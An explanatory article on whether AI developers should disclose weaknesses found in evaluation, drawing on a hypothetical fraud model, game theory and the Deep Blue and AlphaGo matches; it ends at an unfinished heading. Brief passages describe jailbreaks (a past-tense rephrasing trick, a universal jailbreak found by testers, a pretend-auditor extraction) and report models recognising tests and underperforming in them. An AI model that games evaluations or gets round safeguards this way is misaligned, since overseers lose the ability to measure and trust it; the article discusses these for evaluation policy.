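# Should developers keep the weaknesses of their AI systems secret? The disclosure trade-off in capability evaluation

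## What does it mean to keep an AI system's weakness secret?

A weakness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a kind of input or situation in which the system fails more often than its general performance suggests. Developers look for weaknesses by testing their systems, and the tests produce failure data: logs, failed test items, error rates and incident reports. A developer keeps a weakness secret when it withholds some or all of these records from people outside the company. It may do so because it fears that attackers or rivals would use the records, or because the records are embarrassing. People who depend on the system and scientists who study it generally want to see them.

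A hypothetical company sells banks a model that detects card fraud. In the company's test, the model catches 95 of every 100 fraudulent payments. But when a thief splits a theft into many payments of under £10 and spreads them over several shops, the model catches only 30 in 100. The company's engineers have noticed this and, as far as they know, nobody else has. They must now decide whom to tell and how much to reveal.

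### How weaknesses come to light

Capability evaluation means testing what a system can and cannot do. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score for comparing systems. Expert trials and contests against human players serve the same purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses "evaluations" broadly for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impact, before or after release.

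In a benchmark, every system gets the same questions. In red teaming, paid or invited testers try to make one particular system fail, and they can change their approach as they learn how it responds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from its origins in military war games, through computer security, to AI development. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, covers structured efforts to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says that for systems that generate text or images, the term increasingly includes provoking wrong answers as well as breaking security.

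A red team testing the fraud model might spend a week inventing sequences of payments and have a fair chance of finding the small ones, but it could also miss them. Bengio and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they run, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that no weakness exists.

Testers' relationship with the developer affects whether they can discuss what they find. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel distinguish a developer's own staff, outside testers under contract, and researchers who have no contract with the developer. A developer can require its staff and contractors to sign a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn. These agreements let a company share an unreleased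 model with testers without making it public, but they can also prevent testers from disclosing a weakness. Independent researchers have not signed such agreements, although a product's terms of service may forbid some of the methods they need, such as automatic data collection.

The public usually sees the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes the section on limitations as perhaps the most useful for organisations that adopt a system, because it lets them add their own controls. A bank that read there about the small payments could cap the number it lets through in an hour. Developers do not always fill in that section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which are similar documents that cover the model alone. It found technical categories of information in more than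 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. The count does not show why, since a developer that leaves out a safety section may have run the tests and withheld the results, or may never have run them.

### Gaps in ability, in safeguards and in the test

The missed payments are a gap in ability, because the model does part of its job badly. Such gaps are hard to predict from a system's strengths. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning they manage some hard tasks but fail at easier ones. Their examples of the easier tasks, from February 2026, include counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

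A gap in safeguards means that someone can get the system to do a task it is able to do but should refuse. Suppose the fraud company also supplies an assistant that answers questions about blocked payments and must never reveal the scoring rules to customers. If a customer obtains the rules by posing as an auditor, the safeguard has failed even though the answer is correct. Users of general-purpose chatbots call this jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round the safeguards and produce harmful content. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training.

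A test has a gap where its score misstates the model's ability, and the company's figure of 95 hides one. Only 2 of every 100 fraudulent payments in its test set follow the small-payment pattern. The model catches 30 in 100 of those and 96 in 100 of the rest, or about 95 in 100 overall. At a bank where the pattern makes up 20 of every 100 fraudulent payments, the same model would catch about 83 in 100 (0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 30). The company's figure is higher because its test set contains so few of the payments the model usually misses.

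A benchmark score can also be too high because the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions, a fault known as data contamination. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Scores can also be too low. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its models had in some scenarios recognised a test and altered their behaviour. The company warned that a model could underperform in an assessment and so appear less capable than it is.

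When deciding whether to keep a weakness secret, it is better to ask whether anybody wants the system to fail at that particular task than whether the weakness is in its safeguards. An attacker can use a working jailbreak from the day it appears, whereas few people stand to gain by making a chatbot miscount the objects in a photograph. But the fraud model's only purpose is to stop thieves, so a gap in its ability is as useful to a thief as a jailbreak would be.

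### Adversaries, competitors and the people who rely on the system

An adversary is someone who wants the system to fail. For the fraud model, this is the thief. For other systems, it may be a hacker or the human opponent of a game-playing program. An adversary who learns of a weakness early can plan how to exploit it. A thief would open accounts, collect stolen card numbers and work out the spacing of the payments before making the first one.

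A rival developer does not want banks to be robbed, but it could still use the failure data to win customers, copy a fix or claim that its own model is better. Bengio and colleagues count competitive advantage among the legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, and they add that withholding it can also conceal problematic practices. Both points apply to failure data. However, Longpre and Appel point out that flaws often transfer between similar AI systems, so a company that keeps quiet to protect its own position may leave its rival's customers open to the same theft.

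The people who rely on the system include the banks, their cardholders, and scientists who use its results or study how such models fail. The cardholders are in the weakest position, since they did not choose the model and may not know it exists. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares the AI debate with the older one in computer security. It argues that where people can neither understand a technology nor avoid it, transparency has to work through public mechanisms of trust, such as certification and regulation, because individual users will not check the technology themselves.

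When a developer describes a weakness in a public system card, a thief can read about it as easily as a bank's risk officer can. Computer security partly addresses this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer first and the public later.

### How much to withhold

Secrecy also has degrees. The company can withhold that a weakness exists, its general kind, how often it occurs, the inputs that trigger it, or whether the engineers have fixed it. The standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel propose contains similar items: the system's identity, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and, for flaws in the system's outputs, how often the bad outputs appear. A developer can release one of these items without the others, and in the hypothetical fraud case each would lead to different actions.

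| What the company reveals | Thieves (adversaries) | Rival vendors (competitors) | Banks, cardholders and scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Start looking, with no idea where | Tell banks that the product has an unexplained fault | Ask questions; watch all payments more closely |
| Its kind: small payments | Try small payments first | Check their own models for the same fault | Banks cap small payments; cardholders read their statements; scientists test similar models |
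| Its frequency: 70 in 100 missed | Judge whether the pattern repays the effort | Advertise a lower figure, if they have one | Banks estimate losses; scientists correct the headline score |
| The trigger: exact amounts, timing and shops | Copy the sequence | Train their models on the examples | Banks write a precise blocking rule; scientists reproduce the failure |
| Whether a fix exists | Hurry if there is none; otherwise look for banks that have not installed it | Press or drop the sales argument | Banks keep or remove their extra checks; scientists ask for proof |

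The items differ in whom they help. A thief learns little about what to try from a miss rate that doesn't specify the kind of payment, while a bank can use it to decide whether a second fraud check is worth the cost. The exact trigger helps the thief most when banks are slow to act on it. The general kind of weakness is the hardest to decide whether to disclose, because the words "small payments" are enough for a bank to impose a cap and for a thief to begin experimenting.

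Developers and testers do release information piecemeal. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) reported on a test of GPT-5.5, a newly released OpenAI model, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In six hours of expert red teaming, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak" that would let users get round the safeguards on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Readers learned what kind of weakness had existed and how much work it took to find, but not the prompts themselves. OpenAI said that its final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but AISI was unable to run the tests that would have confirmed this. A bank about to remove its extra precautions would therefore want to know whether a weakness described as "fixed" had been checked by an outsider or only declared fixed by the developer.

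Withholding a detail also doesn't guarantee that it stays unknown. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called strategic classification, in which an algorithm accepts or rejects people and they change whatever it looks at. Fear of such gaming is often given as a reason for keeping the algorithms secret, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) names credit scoring as a major example. But people try to game secret algorithms too, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) includes this in its model. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) mentions, as anecdotal evidence, the abundance of online advice on raising one's credit score. It proposes a measure called the "price of opacity", which is the difference between an algorithm's error when users have to learn its rules for themselves and its error when the rules are public.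 If the first error is larger, secrecy has made the algorithm less accurate. A thief could learn about the fraud model in much the same way, by sending small payments and watching which ones clear. That would take time and get some cards blocked, so the company's silence makes the thief's work slower and more expensive.

### The trade-off

Hall and colleagues, who generally favour openness, concede that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out what they are facing. For the fraud company, silence would also give the engineers time to repair the model before thieves hear of the small payments, and would keep a rival from taking over a remedy that the company paid to find. But the model goes on missing the payments whether or not anyone announces the weakness. Banks that do not know of it cannot add their own checks, scientists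 work from a score that is too high, and other developers may build the same fault into their products. Hall and colleagues add that relying mainly on secrecy for protection is risky and can create a false sense of security. These benefits and harms can all apply to the same weakness, and which outweigh the others depends on how soon thieves would find the pattern unaided and how much a bank could do with a warning.

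## How much does an opponent gain from knowing a weakness in advance?

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it keeps adversaries from preparing, since one who has to find a weakness during the contest may run out of time. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, gives a way to calculate how much advance knowledge is worth.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, and it may use chance, such as playing rock half the time. A best response to a fixed strategy is one that scores the most against it on average. Two strategies are in equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can do better by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium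 strategy is to play each move at random one third of the time. When both players do this, their average score is zero, and this average is called the value of the game.

Exploitability is how much a best-prepared opponent can gain against a fixed way of playing, compared with perfect play. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it in a form that amounts to this:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

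Here x is the program's strategy, v is the value of the game to the program, and u(x, y) is the program's average score when the opponent replies with y. The formula takes the minimum because the opponent's best reply is the one that gives the program its lowest average score.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The paper therefore suggests also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a program, for example by the amount of training an opponent needs. Secrecy affects only this second quantity, because publishing a weakness spares the opponent the search for it but doesn't change the program's exploitability.

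### A program that plays too much rock

Suppose a program plays rock in 40% of games, and paper and scissors in 30% each. An opponent who knows this always plays paper, which beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so paper is the best response and the program's exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who does not know about the bias and plays the equilibrium strategy gains nothing on average.

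Could the second opponent find the bias by watching? Suppose they suspect rock and count how often it appears. A common statistical standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the program is unbiased, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it is real. The number of games needed is then roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is one third, p₁ is 0.4, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that match the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 318 games. An opponent who did not know which of the three moves to suspect would need about 450.

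A five-game match is far too short for the opponent to detect the bias. The opponent could suspect a bias after seeing four or more rocks, but the biased program plays that many in only 8.7% of such matches, and an unbiased one does so in 4.5%. A published archive of 1,000 earlier games, however, would contain about 400 rocks, compared with about 333 for an unbiased program. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 archives.

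The table repeats the calculation for larger biases, with the remaining games split equally between paper and scissors. The last column shows the gain an opponent misses by watching before exploiting the bias.

| Share of rock | Informed opponent's gain per game | Gain over five games | Games needed to detect the bias | Gain missed while watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.5 | about 318 | about 32 |
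| 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 | about 52 | about 13 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.0 | about 20 | about 8 |

In a short match, an opponent gains more from knowing about a large bias in advance than about a small one. In a very long match, knowing about a small bias helps more, because an attentive opponent soon notices a large bias anyway but may not notice a small one for hundreds of games.

These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because an opponent can act before reaching statistical confidence. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that keeps a set of strategies the other player might be using, plays cautiously at first, and exploits that player's preferences after enough observations.

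Real programs can be much more predictable than the one in the example. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had language models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that could see the model's probability for each next move and played the counter to the most likely one. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, won 17.0% of rounds and lost 67.1%, a net loss of about 0.5 points a round. The base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, had a net loss of only 0.15 points a round. An ordinary opponent would have to work out these probabilities for itself, so the result measures how much an opponent gains from full disclosure in this game.

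Newer language models are also better at finding such weaknesses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 411 people in 300-round games against 15 simple programs, each with an exploitable pattern. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than the people did. Many of the programs followed their pattern 90% of the time, so these biases were far easier to find than a tendency to play rock 40% of the time. Still, a developer that relies on a weakness being tedious to find should expect opponents to use a language model to look for it.

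### Why a program at equilibrium has nothing to hide

If the program chose each move at random with probability one third, an opponent who always played paper would win a third of the games, lose a third and draw the rest. Any other strategy would also win and lose equally often on average. The developer could therefore publish the three probabilities without giving opponents an advantage, provided that nobody could predict the next random draw. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses this property as a defence. Its prompting method makes a language model's moves follow the intended probabilities more closely, which protects the model against a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent that looks for patterns. A developer that can remove a bias in this way no longer needs to conceal it.

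However, equilibrium play doesn't take advantage of other players' mistakes. Timbers and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors it only ties, on average, with an opponent who plays rock every time. They also tested a near-equilibrium program against a badly flawed opponent at Leduc poker, a small version of the card game, and it won only about 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have taken. For complicated games, nobody can compute the equilibrium. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so a developer can't calculate its program's exploitability exactly, let alone reduce it to zero.

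An opponent who exploits a bias takes a risk too. Always playing paper earns 0.1 points a game against the biased program, but loses 1 point a game to anyone who switches to scissors. The opponent can limit this risk by playing paper in a fifth of games and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. The most they can then lose on average is 0.2 points a game, but their gain against the biased program falls to 0.02. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calls a strategy "ε-safe" if its exploitability is at most ε, so this mixed strategy is 0.2-safe.

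The risk exists only if the program can change. A program with a fixed strategy will keep losing to paper throughout the match. But if the developer has quietly corrected the bias, or showed a false one in earlger games as bait, the opponent's preparation may be wasted or even backfire. Similarly, the thief in the fraud example loses the stolen cards he set aside for small payments if the engineers have closed the gap by the time he uses them.

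### When secrecy has value

What an adversary gains by being told of a weakness is limited by two amounts: what they could take by exploiting it, and what it would cost them to find it unaided. Suppose thieves could take £50,000 through the small-payment gap before the engineers repaired the fraud model. If finding the gap would cost them £80,000 in blocked cards and wasted time, the search isn't worth making, and silence could save the banks the whole £50,000. If it would cost £2,000, a determined gang will probably search. Silence then costs the gang £2,000 and some delay, and the banks still lose most of the money. (Thieves don't know beforehand that there is a gap to find, which makes them somewhat less willing to look than these figures imply.)

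Secrecy is therefore most valuable when the weakness lasts until the adversary can use it, the adversary has few chances to probe the system (as in a five-game match), and each probe takes a lot of money or time, or risks detection. A rival firm's gain from disclosure depends on different conditions.

### Go programs that lost at enormous handicaps

The early history of computer Go shows how much an opponent can gain from knowing a weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 lines, to surround territory. A weaker player may receive a handicap of several stones placed on the board before play begins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30-kyu for beginners to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan upwards, and each rank of difference corresponds to roughly one handicap stone.

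In 1998 very strong players could still beat Go programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones, according to the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). It adds that players who understood and exploited a program's weaknesses could win while giving much larger handicaps than typical players could.

The best-documented case is that of Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, which is a moderate playing strength. computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and Go programs, records that in 1998 he beat HandTalk, one of the leading programs of the 1990s, while giving it 17 stones. (The site's commentary gives the handicap as 20, the figure its table has for his win over another program, Go++.) Müller, in *Computer Go Game Records*, lists further wins by Gailly over HandTalk at 12, 13 and 14 stones. In November 1997, three far stronger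 players, trainee professionals from Taiwan of about amateur 6-dan strength, gave HandTalk only 11 stones, and two of them lost.

On the scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a 6-dan who gives 11 stones is playing at about 6-kyu level, so the trainees' defeat suggests that HandTalk was about that strong. Gailly's 17-stone win puts it near 22-kyu, some 16 ranks lower. The commercial version he played may have been weaker than the one the trainees faced, which could explain part of the difference. The site gives more weight to the many games he had spent investigating the program's weaknesses, and it estimates that persistent play against one program can improve a person's results by nine stones or more.

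Gailly could find HandTalk's failures himself because he had a copy of the program and could play it as often as he liked, so two of the conditions for useful secrecy were missing. The third, persistence, seems to have stopped holding later. By 2003 he had lost to Go++ while giving it only nine stones, although a single game against a newer version is weak evidence.

The most striking handicap win on record is weaker evidence about preparation. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a game in August 1998 in which Martin Müller, a computer scientist and 6-dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won by six points. The program won a leading computer tournament a few months later. But Müller recalled on a mailing list that he had not practised games at such handicaps, and that he had won on the first of three agreed attempts. He was familiar with how such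 software played, since he wrote a Go program himself and had just beaten a small-board program by the same developer at every level. Even so, his win mostly shows how weak the programs of the time were against a strong human.

From about 2008, the leading Go programs chose moves with Monte Carlo methods, which try out many partly random continuations. According to computer-go.info, this made weaknesses harder, though not impossible, to exploit, because an opponent could no longer count on a program repeating a blunder in the same position. The programs were still far from equilibrium play, but some randomness in their moves made studying them less useful.

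### Systems that anyone can query

Many AI systems are now more like Gailly's copy of HandTalk than a match opponent, because anyone with an account can send them thousands of queries. If the rock-playing program were online at a penny a game, the 318 games needed to detect its bias would cost £3.18. West and Potts found a comparable bias by repeatedly asking language models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. About 1,500 answers from each model were enough to show that the models trained to follow instructions strongly favoured 7.

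Subtler weaknesses take more computation to find. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to beat a Go player they had built with the AlphaZero method, in which a system learns by playing itself. Their experiments in large games used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. The program learned to win reliably, although this took much longer when the Go player had more time to examine each move. Its wins depended on a scoring rule common in computer Go, under which stones that look captured stay on the board unless a player takes them. Human players would have awarded those games to the other side. The program could also read the Go player's move probabilities, which a paying customer often cannot see. Other researchers later found a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

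In chess, the same method beat an early version of an AlphaZero player but found no weakness in versions with more training. The researchers think their program never won a game it could start learning from, so the failure does not prove that those versions had no weakness.

When a system is open to the public, keeping a weakness secret can at most force an opponent to spend effort finding it. How much effort depends on how rare the failure is and how much access the opponent has. A developer can make the search harder by limiting queries or blocking accounts that send hundreds of near-identical ones, but both measures would also hinder an independent researcher looking for the same weakness in order to report it.

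## What did secrecy achieve in matches between people and machines?

Secrecy should help most in a match, where the opponent has few chances to probe the program. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo both played champions under these conditions, and both companies withheld information from their opponents. Several participants have since described what the companies knew, so we can judge roughly how much the secrecy mattered.

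### Deep Blue in 1996

In February 1996 Deep Blue played six games in Philadelphia against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* (Doggers) quotes Kasparov calling the match a "guessing contest", because he had no access to the program's games beforehand. He lost the first game, then won three and drew two, winning the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) attributes his win to studying how the program played and finding its weaknesses during the match.

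IBM's team largely agreed. Horgan (1996) interviewed them three weeks later in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Their manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said that Kasparov had learned how strong the machine was and where it was weak, and had changed his style accordingly. Murray Campbell, another team member, pointed out that the rules allowed them to patch the program between games. They had chosen not to because they had no time to test a change properly.

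Kasparov therefore lost at most one game because he lacked information. He also had to learn the program's general habits, because its moves could vary. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's predecessor, told Horgan that the machine might play a different move if the same position came up again, because its many processors did not always finish in the same order.

### The 1997 rematch

After beating IBM's program in Philadelphia, Kasparov visited the company's laboratory, gave a lecture about the match and discussed his impressions with the team. He told Doggers he was sure the team had used some of his advice. IBM then prepared for the rematch in private.

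Schaeffer and Plaat write that before the new version played, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade its chess chip and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had been working full-time on the program since August 1996. Other grandmasters came in to test it. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Campbell describes them as sparring partners who tried to pinpoint weaknesses, which the team then tried, often successfully, to put into words and repair. Some problems were hard to fix because the team had built part of the program's instructions into the chip and couldn't change them the way they could change software. IBM presumably went into the rematch knowing of faults it had not removed, though Campbell doesn't say which.

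Kasparov had asked to see Deep Blue's games and believed that IBM had agreed. But the contract, he told Doggers, covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had played none. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov blames himself for not reading the terms more carefully.

Without Deep Blue's games to study, Kasparov prepared for chess computers in general. The usual advice was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for the machine to misjudge a quiet position. This worked in the first game. In the second, Deep Blue played a closed position, the kind it was supposed to handle badly, so well that Kasparov resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. The next three games were drawn, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

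IBM's secrecy was most effective at hiding that its team had fixed a weakness. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the program had improved most in its evaluation of positions, where the team had worked hard on the types that computers were known to play poorly. Kasparov steered the games towards those types of position.

It is harder to judge how much secrecy contributed to the result. Schaeffer and Plaat give three reasons for Kasparov's defeat: Deep Blue was much better than in 1996, he refused to believe that it could be much better than commercial programs, and he chose openings he rarely played. Seeing a few of Deep Blue's recent games might have corrected his belief and therefore his choice of openings, but the program would have been just as strong.

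His team also guessed wrong about Deep Blue's stored opening moves. Doggers quotes the chess master Malcolm Pein, who says Kasparov's helpers were convinced that Deep Blue took its openings from ChessGenius, a program on general sale, and asked him to buy them a copy. Pein told them they were mistaken. Kasparov doesn't remember the program's name, but he remembers that his preparation included the position from game six. In that game, his seventh move allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight, which wrecked his defence. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* cites his later explanation that he expected the knight to retreat because he assumed the sacrifice was not in the machine's prepared moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that he had simply played two moves in the wrong order. If Kasparov's explanation is right, a wrong guess about something IBM had not disclosed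 helped lose him the deciding game.

### The printouts

Kasparov could not understand how a machine that had found a subtle bishop move in game two could miss a simple draw a few moves later. He suggested that a person might have intervened. He also asked for printouts of the program's logs, which recorded the main line of play it was calculating and how it rated the position. IBM did not supply them during the match.

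Chess programmers had more ordinary explanations. Schaeffer and Plaat say that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its normal allowance, because its first choice had begun to look worse, and that the draw lay slightly further ahead than it could search. According to Doggers, Hsu later attributed the missed draw to a bug. The logs would have helped outsiders check these differing explanations while people still cared about the answer.

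IBM eventually published the logs on the internet. In *Time* on 26 May 1997, two weeks after the match, Kasparov complained that he still had not received the complete printouts. The Chess Programming Wiki lists a forum discussion of the log for game two from June 2003, so the logs became public between those dates.

IBM's reason for withholding the logs weakened with time. During the match, the logs would have shown Kasparov which positions the program overrated, and he could have used this the next day. After the last game, they were valuable only for a rematch. Once IBM had retired Deep Blue, no future opponent could have gained anything from them. The refusal did some harm to IBM's reputation because it left the accusation of cheating without a full answer. It may also have helped IBM during the match. Kasparov told Doggers that game two had "haunted" him for the rest of the match, but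 this was an effect of suspicion and is not evidence about the value of hiding a weakness.

In the *Time* article, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games over 20 days. He asked for the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play beforehand against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present, and for somebody other than IBM to organise the match. Campbell told *Scientific American* that the company declined a rematch because it had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research. Kasparov thinks even a draw would have been a disaster for IBM, which had already won the prize it wanted.

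Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the six games had shown Deep Blue to be better than the best human players. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. IBM had also paid for its match with the champion instead of qualifying through the usual contests, so the machine never had to beat other leading grandmasters, and the positional style of someone like Anatoly Karpov might have troubled it. A simple probability calculation supports their caution. If two equally strong players draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in 1997, a given one of them will score 3½ points or more by luck alone in about 39% of six-game matches. The figure is 19% for 4 points or more, the winning score in 1996.

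### The dispute about game six

Twelve years later, Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who had advised the Deep Blue team, reopened the argument in an interview with the magazine *New In Chess*, summarised in *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009). Illescas said that on the morning of game six the team had worked on the opening variation that Kasparov played that day. Kasparov replied in a letter to the magazine that he had never played the variation before, and that the account went a long way towards justifying his doubts about IBM's behaviour.

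He has since told Doggers that Illescas also said IBM had replaced a guard outside his rest room with a Russian speaker, who could understand what he said to his assistant.

The evidence about the opening is disputed. Hsu and Benjamin said that the knight sacrifice had been in Deep Blue's stored openings for weeks. When Doggers asked Illescas about this by email, Illescas said Benjamin knew more about that opening and deferred to him. Kasparov was unconvinced. These recollections do not establish that IBM cheated. A dated copy of the stored openings, left with a neutral person before the match, would have settled this part of the dispute.

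Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the match officials' honesty but accepted that Kasparov had a point about IBM paying people who were supposed to be impartial. They added that the sponsor's role had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov says the 1996 match was different because the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, organised it.

### AlphaGo's confidential match

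DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, began with more formal secrecy. In 2015 a caller asked Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, whether he was free for a week in October, but would not say why. Manning recalls in the British Go Journal that DeepMind asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement before explaining that it wanted him to referee a match. Its new program, AlphaGo, would play Fan Hui, the European champion. To keep Manning independent, the company sponsored a tournament instead of paying him.

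AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, but Fan won two of the five faster games they played in the afternoons. DeepMind disclosed none of this until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published a paper on the program. Scientists often keep results quiet until a journal publishes them, so the delay may not have been a tactic. But Manning notes that the paper included only the five formal games. A future opponent looking for weaknesses would have been especially interested in the two games AlphaGo lost, even though both sides had played them quickly.

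AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, in Seoul in March 2016. Lee could study the October games, but DeepMind had kept training the program for the five months since then. Jon Diamond, the British Go Association's president, had reviewed the published games and found no obvious weakness. He noticed that the program made some unnecessary moves and tended to play cautiously when ahead and aggressively when behind.

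Go professionals used the same games to estimate AlphaGo's strength. University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that they gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee. It won four of the five. With a 10% chance in each game, it would win at least four games in about one of every 2,000 matches. The professionals may have read the old games correctly, but the program had changed since then.

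DeepMind told Lee that AlphaGo had improved. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, Lee asks on a video call how much stronger the program has become. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, replies that he can't say too much, but that it is significantly stronger. Fan Hui, the outsider who knew most about the program, gave a similar warning the day before the match, but AFP's *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016) reports that he was bound to secrecy about AlphaGo's playing style and the result he expected.

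### The fault that DeepMind could not fix in time

Fan had returned to DeepMind as an adviser after his defeat. The documentary shows him playing AlphaGo morning and afternoon until he found what he calls a "big weakness". A member of the team explains that the program understood most positions extremely well and a few very badly. In those few it could become "completely delusional", for example by treating a group of stones as safe when the opponent could capture it. The developers could not predict which positions would cause this.

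The team was also worried because AlphaGo had lost an internal test game shortly before the match in a way that, one of them says, would have made the company look extremely foolish in public. They tried several repairs and then had to stop changing the code. Someone remarks that the delusions are still a realistic possibility for the match. *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, Crosbie's report on the film's premiere, likewise describes a fault that the engineers knew about with only days to go, when it was too late to fix. DeepMind took AlphaGo to Seoul knowing it had a serious weakness and did not tell Lee.

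Lee Sedol lost the first three games to AlphaGo. At move 78 of game four, in a complicated fight at the centre of the board, he placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at less than one in 10,000. Its next moves puzzled the commentators, and then its estimate of its chance of winning fell sharply. In the control room, the developers saw that it was looking up to 95 moves ahead, where 50 or 60 was normal. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

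The weakness Fan had found is a plausible explanation for the loss, but nobody has confirmed it. The program behaved similarly, misjudging a fight and then playing badly, and one developer says in the film that he wondered at the time whether AlphaGo was becoming delusional. However, Crosbie writes that AlphaGo did not go as badly wrong as the engineers had feared. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo's research, told the University of Toronto while in Seoul that it was difficult to tell exactly which weakness had caused the loss.

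According to a text from the publisher O'Reilly, lead programmer Aja Huang told an audience at a Dutch university in June 2016 that the team had patched the weakness from game four, and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep its advantage. This shows that the program could handle the position in which it had failed, but not how it would do in other positions of the same kind. A bank would have the same question about a fraud model that now caught one particular sequence of small payments.

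A warning from DeepMind that AlphaGo sometimes misjudged whether stones were safe might have helped Lee by persuading him to start difficult fights from the beginning. He was famous for complicated fighting, but he spent the early games experimenting. Commentators described one of his first moves in game one as a strange test of the program, and Fan says in the film that Lee had tried many ways to understand AlphaGo but had not yet played in his own style.

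The benefit would probably have been modest, judging by two other games. AlphaGo won game one, which also contained a hard fight. By game five Lee knew the program could break down, and its developers feared throughout the game that it was misreading the board again, but it still won. Knowing the general kind of weakness was of little use without knowing what triggered it, and DeepMind didn't know that either. DeepMind's silence probably protected it more from embarrassment than from losing the match.

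### The anonymous "Master" games

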